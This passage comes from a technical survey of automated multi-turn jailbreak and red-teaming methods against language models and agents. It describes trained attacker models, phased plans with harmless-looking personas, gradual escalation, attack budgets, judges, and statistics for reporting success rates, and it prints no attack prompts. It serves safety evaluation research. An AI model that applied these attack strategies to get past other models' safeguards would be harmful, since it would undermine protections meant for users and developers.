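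The target in the main experiment was a fine-tuned GPT-2, so the success rates give little information about current chatbots. With its usual settings, the curiosity attacker succeeded far less often against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and DiveR-CT was more successful and more varied against them. Both sets of criticisms of the curiosity reward come from developers of competing methods, who may not have tuned it as carefully as their own. All these attackers also write single messages. In a conversation, an attacker could score well for novel wording while following the same plan every time, and neither measure would necessarily detect this.

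### Learning from stored conversations

DialTree produces new conversations throughout training, which takes a lot of compute because the target has to answer every message. An attacker can also learn from previously collected conversations.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained an attacker called HARM on the human attacks from Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study. They trained the model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on the human side of each conversation instead of the assistant's replies used in ordinary chatbot training, so it learned to write the attacker's messages.

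A second stage adapted the attacker to particular targets. On every turn, the attacker wrote several candidate messages, the target answered each one, and a scoring model picked the message that drew the least safe reply. The program then fine-tuned the attacker on the selected messages, mixed with the human data. Zhang and colleagues chose this method, called rejection sampling, because full online reinforcement learning took too long with multi-turn conversations.

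Tests of HARM used five-turn conversations and measured how often the target's safety score fell by at least a set amount from one turn to the next. The second stage raised this "flipping rate" against all three targets, most of all against those that had resisted best. The measure works well for sudden failures but can miss gradual ones. For example, a six-point threshold would miss an eight-point decline spread evenly over four turns.

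The selection rule has a similar bias, since it keeps the message with the worst immediate reply, regardless of whether a message prepares for a later success. HARM can still learn some of this preparation from the human dialogues.

Zhang and colleagues also start each conversation with a question from a separate, systematically generated set of about 128,000. They argue that this makes collapse less likely because the attacker has to continue from many different openings. That is plausible, but they measured safety scores and flipping rates, not the variety of HARM's own messages.

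### Steering an attacker without changing it

In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) leave the attacker's language model unchanged and train a small, separate planner network to steer it. Before each message, the planner reads a numerical summary of the conversation and produces 64 numbers. A fixed conversion turns these into two artificial tokens, which the program places in front of the conversation. The tokens work like a two-word instruction but don't correspond to actual words.

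In training, the planner first learns to produce tokens that leave the attacker's normal behaviour unchanged. The program then adds random noise to the tokens, stores the resulting conversations with their scores, and trains the planner on them by reinforcement learning. Because the language model itself never changes, it can't lose its fluency or message format as DialTree's attacker did.

For red-teaming, Li and colleagues stored 120,000 three-turn conversations between two copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Steering raised the success rate on 159 HarmBench goals from 5.0% to 28.9% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 3.1% to 18.9% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which the planner had not trained against. The gains are much larger than chance would explain, but the attacker had practised on the same 159 goals, so the figures don't measure how well it handles new ones.

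*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer test that does include new goals. It describes a system for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest in which some teams attack coding assistants and others defend them. One component of the system, Red-DAT, uses the same kind of planner. It learned its starting behaviour from 10,000 stored five-turn conversations and was then trained by reinforcement learning on another 10,000 with added noise.

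Horal and colleagues also added a penalty for harmful wording in the attacker's own messages. Its weight starts at 0.25 on the first turn and falls to zero on the fifth, which encourages the attacker to start mildly and lets it escalate later. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target | Practised goals: unsteered | Practised goals: steered | Practised goals: steered, with penalty | New goals: unsteered | New goals: steered |
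|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.25 | 74.25 | 75.00 | 76.25 | 77.25 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59.50 | 64.25 | 66.25 | 51.00 | 57.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.75 | 43.00 | 43.75 | 30.50 | 33.50 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 75.25 | 77.50 | 79.50 | 66.25 | 70.25 |

All the differences favour steering, but they are small. Every rate is a multiple of 0.25, which is consistent with 400 conversations per figure. If so, the standard error of a difference would be up to 3.5 points, and most of the individual gains could be chance. A small real effect is still likely, since the gains appear on all four targets and on new goals. The gains are far below the 24 points that Li and colleagues found, perhaps because the unsteered attacker here was already much stronger.

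One variant trained the planner on conversations with Llama first and Claude 3 Haiku second. It did well against Haiku (65.0%), but against Llama it fell back to the unsteered rate, and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was slightly below that rate. Later training may have overwritten what the planner learned earlier, though the differences are too small to be sure. A written library doesn't have this problem, because adding an entry about one target leaves the other entries intact.

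### What a fixed store cannot teach

A stored conversation shows only how the target answered the messages it received. For any other message, the training algorithm has to estimate the result. That estimate may be badly wrong, and it isn't corrected until the attacker tries the message on a real target. The added noise helps, but it mostly produces variations on what the attacker already does, so the attacker probably won't discover an approach unlike any in the stored conversations.

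A store of five-turn conversations also contains no sixth turn, so the attacker can't learn from it what to do there. Like a written library, the store goes out of date when the developer updates the target. A tester can partly fix this by collecting new conversations with the updated target and training the attacker again, as HARM's second stage does for each group of targets.

### Success counts that a tester can read

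RedTWIZ also learns in a much simpler way, by counting how often each of its seven attack methods, including Red-DAT, has succeeded against a target. In offline tests, it spent the first 200 episodes trying all seven about equally often, then used the counts to choose methods for the next 200.

Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, continuing to rotate through the methods gave a success rate of 29%, while the best way of using the counts gave 70.5%. This gain is far larger than any gain from steering, although it comes from choosing among methods rather than improving one. A tester can read, correct and reset the counts.

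Counts can narrow an attacker's choices too. Against Llama-3.1-8B, one selection rule chose the same method for 147 of the 200 episodes. Horal and colleagues preferred a rule that picks the method with the highest value of

success rate + 2 × √(ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the total number of episodes and nᵢ is the number in which the system used method i. The second term is large for methods it has rarely tried. With this rule, no method accounted for more than 57 of the 200 episodes, and overall success was 84% instead of 85%. In this test, keeping the search broad cost almost nothing.

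### When the target is trained as well

The methods so far leave the target unchanged while the attacker learns. Developers usually want to fix what an attacker finds, so some methods train the attacker and the target in turn. Beutel and colleagues describe MART (Ge and colleagues, 2023) as one such method, which alternates red-teaming with training on the resulting data. Training in which both models keep improving by playing against each other is often called self-play.

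Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, treat the exchange as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They were partly trying to prevent collapse. As an example, they give an attacker trained against a fixed target, 78% of whose questions concerned just two crimes. Their Red Teaming Game keeps a growing collection of attackers and targets:

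1. Train a new attacker against a mixture of all the targets so far, with an extra reward for diversity, and add it to the collection.
2. Train a new target against a mixture of the attackers, and add it too.
3. Test the attackers against the targets, and use the results to decide how often each should appear in the next round's mixtures.

Keeping the old opponents prevents a new attacker from specialising in the latest target's weaknesses. The aim is an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side could gain much if only it changed its behaviour. After 15 rounds, the amount the two sides could still gain in this way had fallen from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the game's scoring scale.

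Both sides were 3-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the absolute rates are of historical interest. The approximate success rates in the later turns of their three-turn conversations still show why results from different training rounds aren't comparable:

| | Untrained target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker | 40% | Near 0% |
| Final attacker | 70% | 10% |

The attacker improved by 30 points against the same untrained target, but its success in each round fell from 40% to 10% because the target improved more. A reader given only each round's own result could easily conclude that the attacker had got worse.

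A fixed attacker can also make a target look safer than it is. Ma and colleagues trained one target against a fixed attacker until the target's replies averaged a toxicity score of −9.65, where anything below zero counts as safe. The same target averaged +7.43 against an attacker from the game.

In a more recent example, the RedTWIZ team's success rate was 27.83% in the first tournament, 34.93% in the second and 12.29% in the third. Between the first and second, the team added three attack methods and the selection system. Before the third, it refined its attacks further, but the defending teams had also improved their models, which Horal and colleagues say partly explains the drop. Without a test of the third tournament's attacks on the second tournament's defenders, nobody can tell how much the attacks had improved.

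An attacker's success rate can also fall because the target refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the model Zephyr with 3,808 additional examples based on its unsafe replies, it became safer in conversation, but its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 2.8% to 16.0%. Results from a trained target should therefore include a test on harmless requests.

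Testers can separate the two sides' progress by saving a copy of each model after every round. After 15 rounds there are 16 versions of each model, counting the starting one, so testing every pair would take 256 comparisons. It is usually enough to test every attacker against the first target and the first attacker against every target. Testing each target with an attacker that took no part in the training is also useful. Ma and colleagues warn that if one side collapses, both may settle into repetitive exchanges unlike anything the scoring model has learned to judge. Scores in training could then be excellent but a poor measure of how the models perform outside it.

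## Counting results over many episodes

An attacker's success rate depends on how many tries it gets at each goal. If a target fails on 5% of independent tries, an attacker succeeds on 5% of goals with one try and 40% with ten, although the target is equally safe in both cases. Readers therefore can't interpret a success rate without knowing how many tries the attacker had, which papers often report only in an appendix.

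### What ASR@n counts

Many papers put a number after the abbreviation, as in ASR@10. It looks like a budget, but its meaning varies:

- Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, count trials of a fixed script. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, and ASR@10 is the share of scripts that work at least once in ten trials. Only the target's random sampling changes from one trial to the next.
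- Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, count attempts by an attacker that can write something new each time.
- Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, use the number for a harm score. Their ASR@4 is the share of goals on which a judge gave some reply at least 4 out of 5.

When the number is a score threshold, ASR@5 can be lower than ASR@4 because a score of 5 is harder to reach. A reader who mistakes the number for a budget of attempts will wonder why an extra attempt lowered the success rate. The same notation could also mean success within n turns, like the ten-turn rates that Feng and colleagues report. Ten turns make up a single conversation, whereas ten trials of a six-turn script draw up to 60 replies. Writing the budget out in words is safer.

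The choice of n can reverse a ranking. Song and colleagues compared five sets of scripted conversations. These are the success rates in percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Benchmark | 1 trial | Up to 5 trials | Up to 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak | 69.6 | 84.9 | 88.5 |
| MHJ | 67.8 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| SafeDialBench | 63.2 | 82.5 | 87.1 |
| CoSafe | 55.7 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
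| RedQueen | 38.3 | 78.1 | 89.0 |

RedQueen rises from last place to first. It trails MultiBreak by 31 points at one trial but ends half a point ahead, a negligible lead. With Llama Guard as the judge, RedQueen reaches only 44.9% after ten trials, compared with 89.0% for MultiBreak.

Judge errors add up over trials as they do over turns. Song and colleagues compared the GPT-based judge with human labels and found that it had wrongly flagged 13.3% of this target's harmless replies. If those errors were independent, a script that never works would still have a 76% chance of at least one false success in ten trials. The true figure is probably lower, because errors tend to recur on the same scripts.

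A tester who runs all n attempts on every goal can estimate the success rate at any smaller budget. If a goal falls in c of n independent attempts, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in ten attempts, a budget of three attempts would succeed 53% of the time. Averaging this figure over all goals gives the expected success rate at k attempts. The formula doesn't work for attempts that learn from earlier ones, because their order then matters.

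### How attacks spend their budget

TRACE is a defence that makes a model assess the whole conversation before each reply. (Feng and colleagues tested an attacker of the same name.) To evaluate the defence, Miah and colleagues ran seven published multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful behaviours. Each attack had its own judge and its own rules for using the budget. The last column below shows the maximum number of replies an attack could get for one goal, found by multiplying its limits.

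| Attack | Attempts per goal | Limit per attempt | Stops at first success | Most replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | 6, in sequence | 3 turns | Yes | 18 |
| X-Teaming | 3, in parallel | 7 turns | No | 21 |
| ActorAttack | 3, in sequence | 7 turns | Yes | 21 |
| AMA | 9, as 3 streams of 3 | 3 turns | Yes | 27 |
| Crescendo | 3, in parallel | 10 turns | No | 30 |
| FITD | 3, in sequence | 35 queries | Yes | 105 |
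| Chain of Attack | 3 parallel streams | 10 rounds of up to 5 turns | Yes | 150 |

Against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, Chain of Attack succeeded on 98.3% of goals and ActorAttack on 45.0%. Chain of Attack could also get seven times as many replies, and it is unclear from these figures how much of its lead came from the extra replies. Miah and colleagues warn that success rates under such different rules are not always comparable.

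Stopping at the first success doesn't change the success rate as long as one success is enough and the attempts don't influence each other, but it hides how fragile the target is. If the first of three attempts works and the program stops, nobody learns whether the other two would have worked. Attempts in sequence can also use feedback from earlier failures, as ICON's do, so three of them may be more likely to produce a success than three in parallel.

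To combine success and effort in one figure, Miah and colleagues calculate a cost per success:

cost per success = average budget used per goal / success rate

The Defense Robustness Index divides this figure for a defended model by the same figure for the undefended one. With TRACE in place, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 90.8% to 20.8%, a factor of 4.4. The index was higher, at 6.4, because failed conversations run to their full length and so use more turns.

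The index becomes unstable when successes are rare, so a reader needs the counts as well as the ratio. The index of 122 for ICON, which would indicate a very strong defence, is based on two successes in 120 goals, a rate of 1.7%. An earlier training stage of the same defence allowed three successes and scored 83. With no successes, the index would be infinite.

### Five attacks with equal budgets and judges

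*MT-JailBench* compares five attacks on 159 behaviours from HarmBench under two budgets. The original budget keeps each attack's own settings and allows up to 50 exchanges with the target. The equal budget allows every attack ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn, and no restarts. ActorBreaker comes from the team behind ActorAttack. Each cell gives the success rate in percent with the original budget, then with the equal one.

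| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 → 79.3 | 24.1 → 24.8 | 72.3 → 73.0 | 61.0 → 57.9 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 → 80.5 | 81.1 → 45.9 | 97.5 → 84.3 | 83.7 → 62.9 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 → 30.8 | 35.2 → 15.1 | 59.8 → 23.9 | 52.2 → 25.2 |
| FITD | 86.8 → 79.3 | 71.1 → 65.4 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 93.1 → 88.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 → 71.7 | 56.6 → 31.8 | 89.9 → 69.2 | 76.6 → 45.3 |

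ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes against every target, and X-Teaming lost 16 to 31 points. Both normally abandon a failing conversation and start again with a different plan, which they can't do under the equal budget. Crescendo hardly changed. Its five-point gain on GPT-4o is probably noise, since a smaller budget shouldn't help and the standard error of such a difference is about five points.

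Giving every attack the same budget can still favor some of them. A limit of ten exchanges without restarts suits an attack that holds one steady conversation, but it disables part of an attack that relies on restarts. Someone who can run 50 exchanges would care more about the left-hand figures.

The choice of judge made an even larger difference for some attacks. The next table gives two success rates for each attack, both at the original budgets. The left-hand rate uses the attack's own judge. The right-hand rate counts a success only if three judges agree: the yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and FITD, and a five-point judge adapted from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming.

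| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 → 64.8 | 24.1 → 19.0 | 72.3 → 64.8 | 61.0 → 52.8 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 → 49.1 | 81.1 → 20.8 | 97.5 → 44.0 | 83.7 → 41.5 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 → 43.4 | 35.2 → 25.8 | 59.8 → 37.1 | 52.2 → 29.6 |
| FITD | 86.8 → 17.6 | 71.1 → 12.0 | 92.5 → 23.3 | 93.1 → 25.2 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 → 72.6 | 56.6 → 37.7 | 89.9 → 79.3 | 76.6 → 59.5 |

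FITD's success rate fell by 59 to 69 points. The right-hand figures are also inaccurate, because requiring three votes rejects real successes that one judge misses. And if an attack stopped when its own lenient judge reported success, it never used its remaining budget to try to pass the other two judges.

Averaging over the four targets shows what happens to the ranking. The averages use the figures above and a further run in *MT-JailBench* with both the equal budget and the three-judge rule.

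| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Equal budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | **88.7** | 68.4 | 38.9 | 32.7 |
| FITD | 85.9 | **81.5** | 19.5 | 19.2 |
| X-Teaming | 77.8 | 54.5 | **62.3** | 45.8 |
| Crescendo | 57.9 | 58.8 | 50.4 | **48.8** |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0 | 23.8 | 34.0 | 16.7 |

A different method leads in each column. Under both controls, Crescendo leads on three of the four targets, and X-Teaming leads on GPT-5 by 25.2% to 18.3%. The three-point gap between their averages is too small to show which is better. FITD's drop from 86% to 19% is far too large to be due to chance, and nearly all of it comes from the judges.

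### Whether a conversation beats repeated single tries

Feng and colleagues point out that extra turns also give an attack more chances to succeed. *Multi-turn Jailbreaks are Simpler than They Seem* (2025) argues that repeated sampling of single-turn attacks reproduces much of the apparent advantage of multi-turn attacks.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Three seven-turn episodes, X-Teaming's budget in the table of seven attacks, draw up to 21 replies. If a single message works 5% of the time, independently on each try, 21 separate messages succeed on

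1 − 0.95²¹ = 65.9%

of goals. Three seven-turn episodes have to beat that figure before anyone can credit the conversation. If they succeed on 60% of goals, the attacker would have done better with 21 unconnected messages. The messages would also have been cheaper. At 500 tokens per turn and without caching, the three episodes process 42,000 tokens and the 21 messages 10,500. The price of the episodes would buy 84 single messages, which would succeed on 98.7% of goals.

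The calculation assumes that all goals are equally hard. Suppose instead that each try succeeds 10% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half. The average success rate per try is still 5%, but 21 tries now succeed at least once on only 44.5% of goals. A tester should therefore measure the baseline by running the single-message attempts instead of calculating it from a one-try rate.

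Several results favour the sceptics. Kour and colleagues found that five separate attempts scored slightly higher for harm than a five-turn conversation. Belaire and colleagues found that six of seven existing attacks did worse against GPT-5.4-mini when the target could see the earlier turns. Miah and colleagues also ran AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-message attacker with a strategy library, for up to ten attempts per goal. It succeeded on 90.8% of goals against the undefended Llama model, the same rate as X-Teaming with its three conversations. This tie is only suggestive, because the two attacks may have had different judges and AutoDAN-Turbo is much more elaborate than plain resampling.

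Repeated sampling can also substitute for varied plans in multi-turn attacks. *MT-JailBench* compared repeated runs of one fixed plan with runs that each followed a different plan, keeping the retry rules the same. The fixed plan reached a high success rate within a few runs, and the varied plans eventually caught up. Much of the apparent benefit of diverse plans may come from the additional runs.

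In the DialTree experiment, the most harmful replies became more common over the first four turns, which independent resampling would not explain. However, an attacker that learns from each reply could produce such a rise even if the target had no access to earlier turns.

Song and colleagues compared their multi-turn scripts with single-turn prompts for the same harmful requests, at one trial each. The scripts worked more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single-turn prompts did worst, the gain from six-turn scripts was as large as 44.8%. But the scripts had already been selected for success against several models, while the single-turn prompts came from a different system and had not been selected this way. The comparison also didn't include repeated single-turn trials, so it doesn't directly test the sceptical claim.

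A direct test needs three arms with the same attacker, goals, judge and number of replies:

1. The attacker sends separate messages and remembers nothing between them.
2. The attacker remembers its earlier messages and the replies, but the target sees only the latest message.
3. Both sides see the whole conversation.

If arm 2 beats arm 1, the attacker is learning from refusals. Only arm 3 beating arm 2 shows that the history itself weakens the target. On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right about many older attacks on goals that a single reply can satisfy. Their case is weaker for attackers trained on whole conversations and for agent tasks that nobody could complete in one exchange.

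### STING: phases, plans and two judges

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, measure how many tries an attacker needs for such agent tasks. Their system, STING (Sequential Testing of Illicit N-step Goal execution), works like this:

1. A planning model, called the strategist, writes up to ten different plans for a goal. Each plan gives the simulated user a harmless-looking identity and divides the goal into phases, about three on average.
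2. The attacker works on the first phase and sends the target one message per turn.
3. A refusal judge decides whether the target declined. If the target tried to use a tool and the tool failed, that is not a refusal.
4. If there was no refusal, a completion judge checks whether the target did what the phase requires. A promise to help doesn't count, and neither does a link that the user would have to open.
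5. If the phase is incomplete, the attacker reads the judge's reason and tries again. Otherwise it moves on to the next phase.
6. The plan succeeds when the target has completed every phase, and fails if this takes more than ten turns. After a failure, the program tries the next plan. After a success, it goes on to the next goal.

The whole budget is therefore ten plans of ten turns, or 100 turns per goal, which is abundant in MT-JailBench's terms. An attack that ends after its first plan would use at most a tenth of it.

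Human reviewers found both judges accurate. When the completion judge reported a finished phase, it was right 99% of the time, and it recognised 94% of the phases that the target had finished. A four-phase plan needs four correct verdicts, so at 94% each, the judge would recognise all four at the first opportunity only 78% of the time. The attacker can usually recover from a miss by repeating the phase, but that uses up a turn.

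Talokar and colleagues tested STING on the public tasks of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests for agents. AgentHarm's scoring program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right way. For each prompt, the researchers kept the highest score across all plans. The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Target | One direct prompt | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans | X-Teaming, up to 5 plans |
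|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |

X-Teaming was built for chatbots, not for agents with tools. Even with five plans, it did worse than a single direct prompt, so extra turns don't help an attack that is wrong for the task.

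STING's lead over the direct prompt does not isolate the effect of conversation, because the direct prompt had one try while STING had up to 100 turns and kept its best result. For Gemini 3 Flash, the five-point gain is smaller than the margin of error on either score. A fairer baseline would reword the direct prompt many times and also keep the best score. Rewording matters because most targets ran at temperature 0, where an identical prompt would tend to get much the same reply.

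STING's success rate and the AgentHarm score can also move in opposite directions. When the prompts named the tools to use, GPT-5.1's AgentHarm score rose from 31.4% to 36.7%, but STING's success rate fell from 49.8% to 38.6%. One reason is that a target can sometimes satisfy a phase using information it already has, without calling the tools that AgentHarm's program checks for. Talokar and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

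### The discovery curve

STING records the number of the first plan that succeeds on each goal. This is the same kind of data as the time until a patient relapses or a machine breaks down, and the statistics for it are called survival analysis. Let S be the first successful plan. The discovery curve is the share of goals that have fallen by plan s:

Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s)

A steep early rise means that the target gives way quickly. To summarise the curve in one number, Talokar and colleagues add up its values over all the plans in the budget and call the result Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD):

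RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S_max)

Suppose two attacks each get four plans per goal on the same ten goals. Attack A succeeds on four goals, with first successes at plans 1, 1, 2 and 4. Attack B also succeeds on four, with first successes at plans 3, 4, 4 and 4.

| | Dis(1) | Dis(2) | Dis(3) | Dis(4) | RMJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Attack B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

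Both have a success rate of 40%, but attack A finds its successes much sooner. If the program stops at the first success, RMJD also gives the average number of plans used per goal:

plans used = S_max + success rate − RMJD

This comes to 3.2 plans for attack A and 3.9 for attack B. Dividing each figure by the attack's success rate gives the number of plans per success, the measure Miah and colleagues use, which is 8 for A and 9.75 for B.

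RMJD can't replace the success rate. An attack that breaks three goals with its first plan and nothing afterwards also has an RMJD of 1.2, although it succeeds on 30% of goals instead of 40%. The maximum value equals the number of plans, so results for five plans and ten plans are not comparable unless the tester reads both off the curve at the same point. RMJD also counts every plan the same, even if one failed after two turns and another after ten. For attacks with very different episode lengths, a curve over turns or tokens is fairer.

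If every unsolved goal gets the full number of plans, the discovery curve is just a running total. Survival analysis becomes useful when some goals drop out early. Suppose two of ten goals fall to plan 1, and then an outage ends the test for two others. Of the six that remain, three fall to plan 2. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which STING's analysis uses, multiplies the shares that survive each plan among the goals still in the test:

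1 − (8/10) × (3/6) = 60%

Counting the two lost goals as failures would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 62.5%. The 62.5% estimate is right only if the outage had nothing to do with how hard the goals were.

The same data can show whether some condition makes success more likely on each try. The *hazard* is the chance that the next plan works on a goal that has resisted all the earlier ones. Talokar and colleagues used a Cox model to compare the hazard in six languages with the hazard in English. The model compares languages within the same goal, so easier goals can't make a language look more dangerous. The hazard in Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08 times the English hazard against Gemini 3 Flash (95% interval), while the hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times the English hazard against Qwen3-Next. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Five of the 18 comparisons had intervals that excluded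 a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference from English. Chance alone would produce about one such interval.

### Margins of error and repeated goals

Ten episodes on one goal provide less information than one episode on each of ten goals, because most of the ten will succeed if the goal is easy and none will if the target reliably refuses it. The same applies to several wordings of one request. A margin of error that treats all these episodes as independent will usually be too narrow, as also happens when episodes share a growing memory.

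STING's test set has 176 prompts, but they are four versions each of 44 behaviours. For the 88 prompts without tool names, Talokar and colleagues report a success rate of 49.8% against GPT-5.1, plus or minus 10.2 points. That is almost exactly what 88 independent prompts would give (10.4 points), although they contain only 44 behaviours, in two versions each. The earlier correction for correlated episodes applies here too. With m versions per goal and a correlation of c between their results, it widens the margin by a factor of

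√(1 + (m − 1)c)

If each behaviour has two versions whose results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error grows from 10.4 to 12.7 points. If both versions always succeed or fail together, it grows to 14.7 points.

A tester can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole goals:

1. Draw goals at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some goals will appear twice and others not at all.
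2. For each goal drawn, take all its wordings and episodes together.
3. Recalculate the success rate, or the RMJD.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

This method is called a cluster bootstrap. To compare two attacks, the tester should draw the same goals for both in each resample and recalculate the difference. Much of the variation in difficulty between goals then cancels out. The interval still tends to be too narrow with fewer than about 30 goals, and the only real remedy is to add more goals.

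### What zero successes can show

A test in which nothing succeeds needs a different calculation. Resampling a list of failures produces only failures, so a bootstrap would give an interval from 0% to 0%. The interval formula in Talokar and colleagues' appendix doesn't work either, because it takes the logarithm of zero.

The usual solution is to find the highest failure rate that would still produce zero successes 5% of the time. For n independent episodes, this upper limit is

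1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. It is 9.5% after 30 episodes, 3.0% after 100 and 1.0% after 300. If the judge misses a fifth of real successes, the limit for 300 episodes rises to about 1.2%.

The count of episodes can again be misleading. Suppose the 300 episodes consist of six on each of 50 goals. If we want to estimate what share of similar goals an attacker might achieve within six episodes, the sample size is 50, and the upper limit is 5.8%.

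Even a true failure rate of 1% per try may not be reassuring, because an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The upper limit on the failure rate also applies only to the attacker and turn limit used in the test.

### A minimum reporting list

These items let a reader interpret a success rate and compare it with another:

- The goals: how many there are, where they come from, how many wordings each has, and how many the tester excluded because of errors.
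- The models: the versions of the target, the attacker and any planner. In one test of STING, replacing the planner with a weaker model lowered the average AgentHarm score from 70.2% to 58.8%.
- The budget per goal: turns per episode, rollbacks, episodes, and whether refused messages count. The average number of replies used should stand beside the maximum.
- The order of attempts: parallel or sequential, what the attacker keeps between them, and whether it stops at the first success.
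- The judges: which one stops an episode, which one decides the final result, their thresholds, and their error rates on a sample that people have labelled.
- The scoring rule, such as final turn or any turn, and the meaning of any number after an @ sign.
- The number of first successes at each attempt, from which anyone can draw the discovery curve.
- An interval that treats each goal as one unit.
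- The result of single-message attempts with the same number of replies.

A short paragraph can hold the most important of these. In this invented example, each goal has one wording:

The attacker succeeded on 40 of 100 goals (95% interval: 31% to 50%) within three episodes of at most seven turns each, without rollbacks. It stopped working on a goal after the first success that both judges confirmed. It succeeded on 22 goals in the first episode, 11 in the second and 7 in the third, which gives an RMJD of 0.95. With 21 separate messages per goal, the same attacker succeeded on 35 goals.
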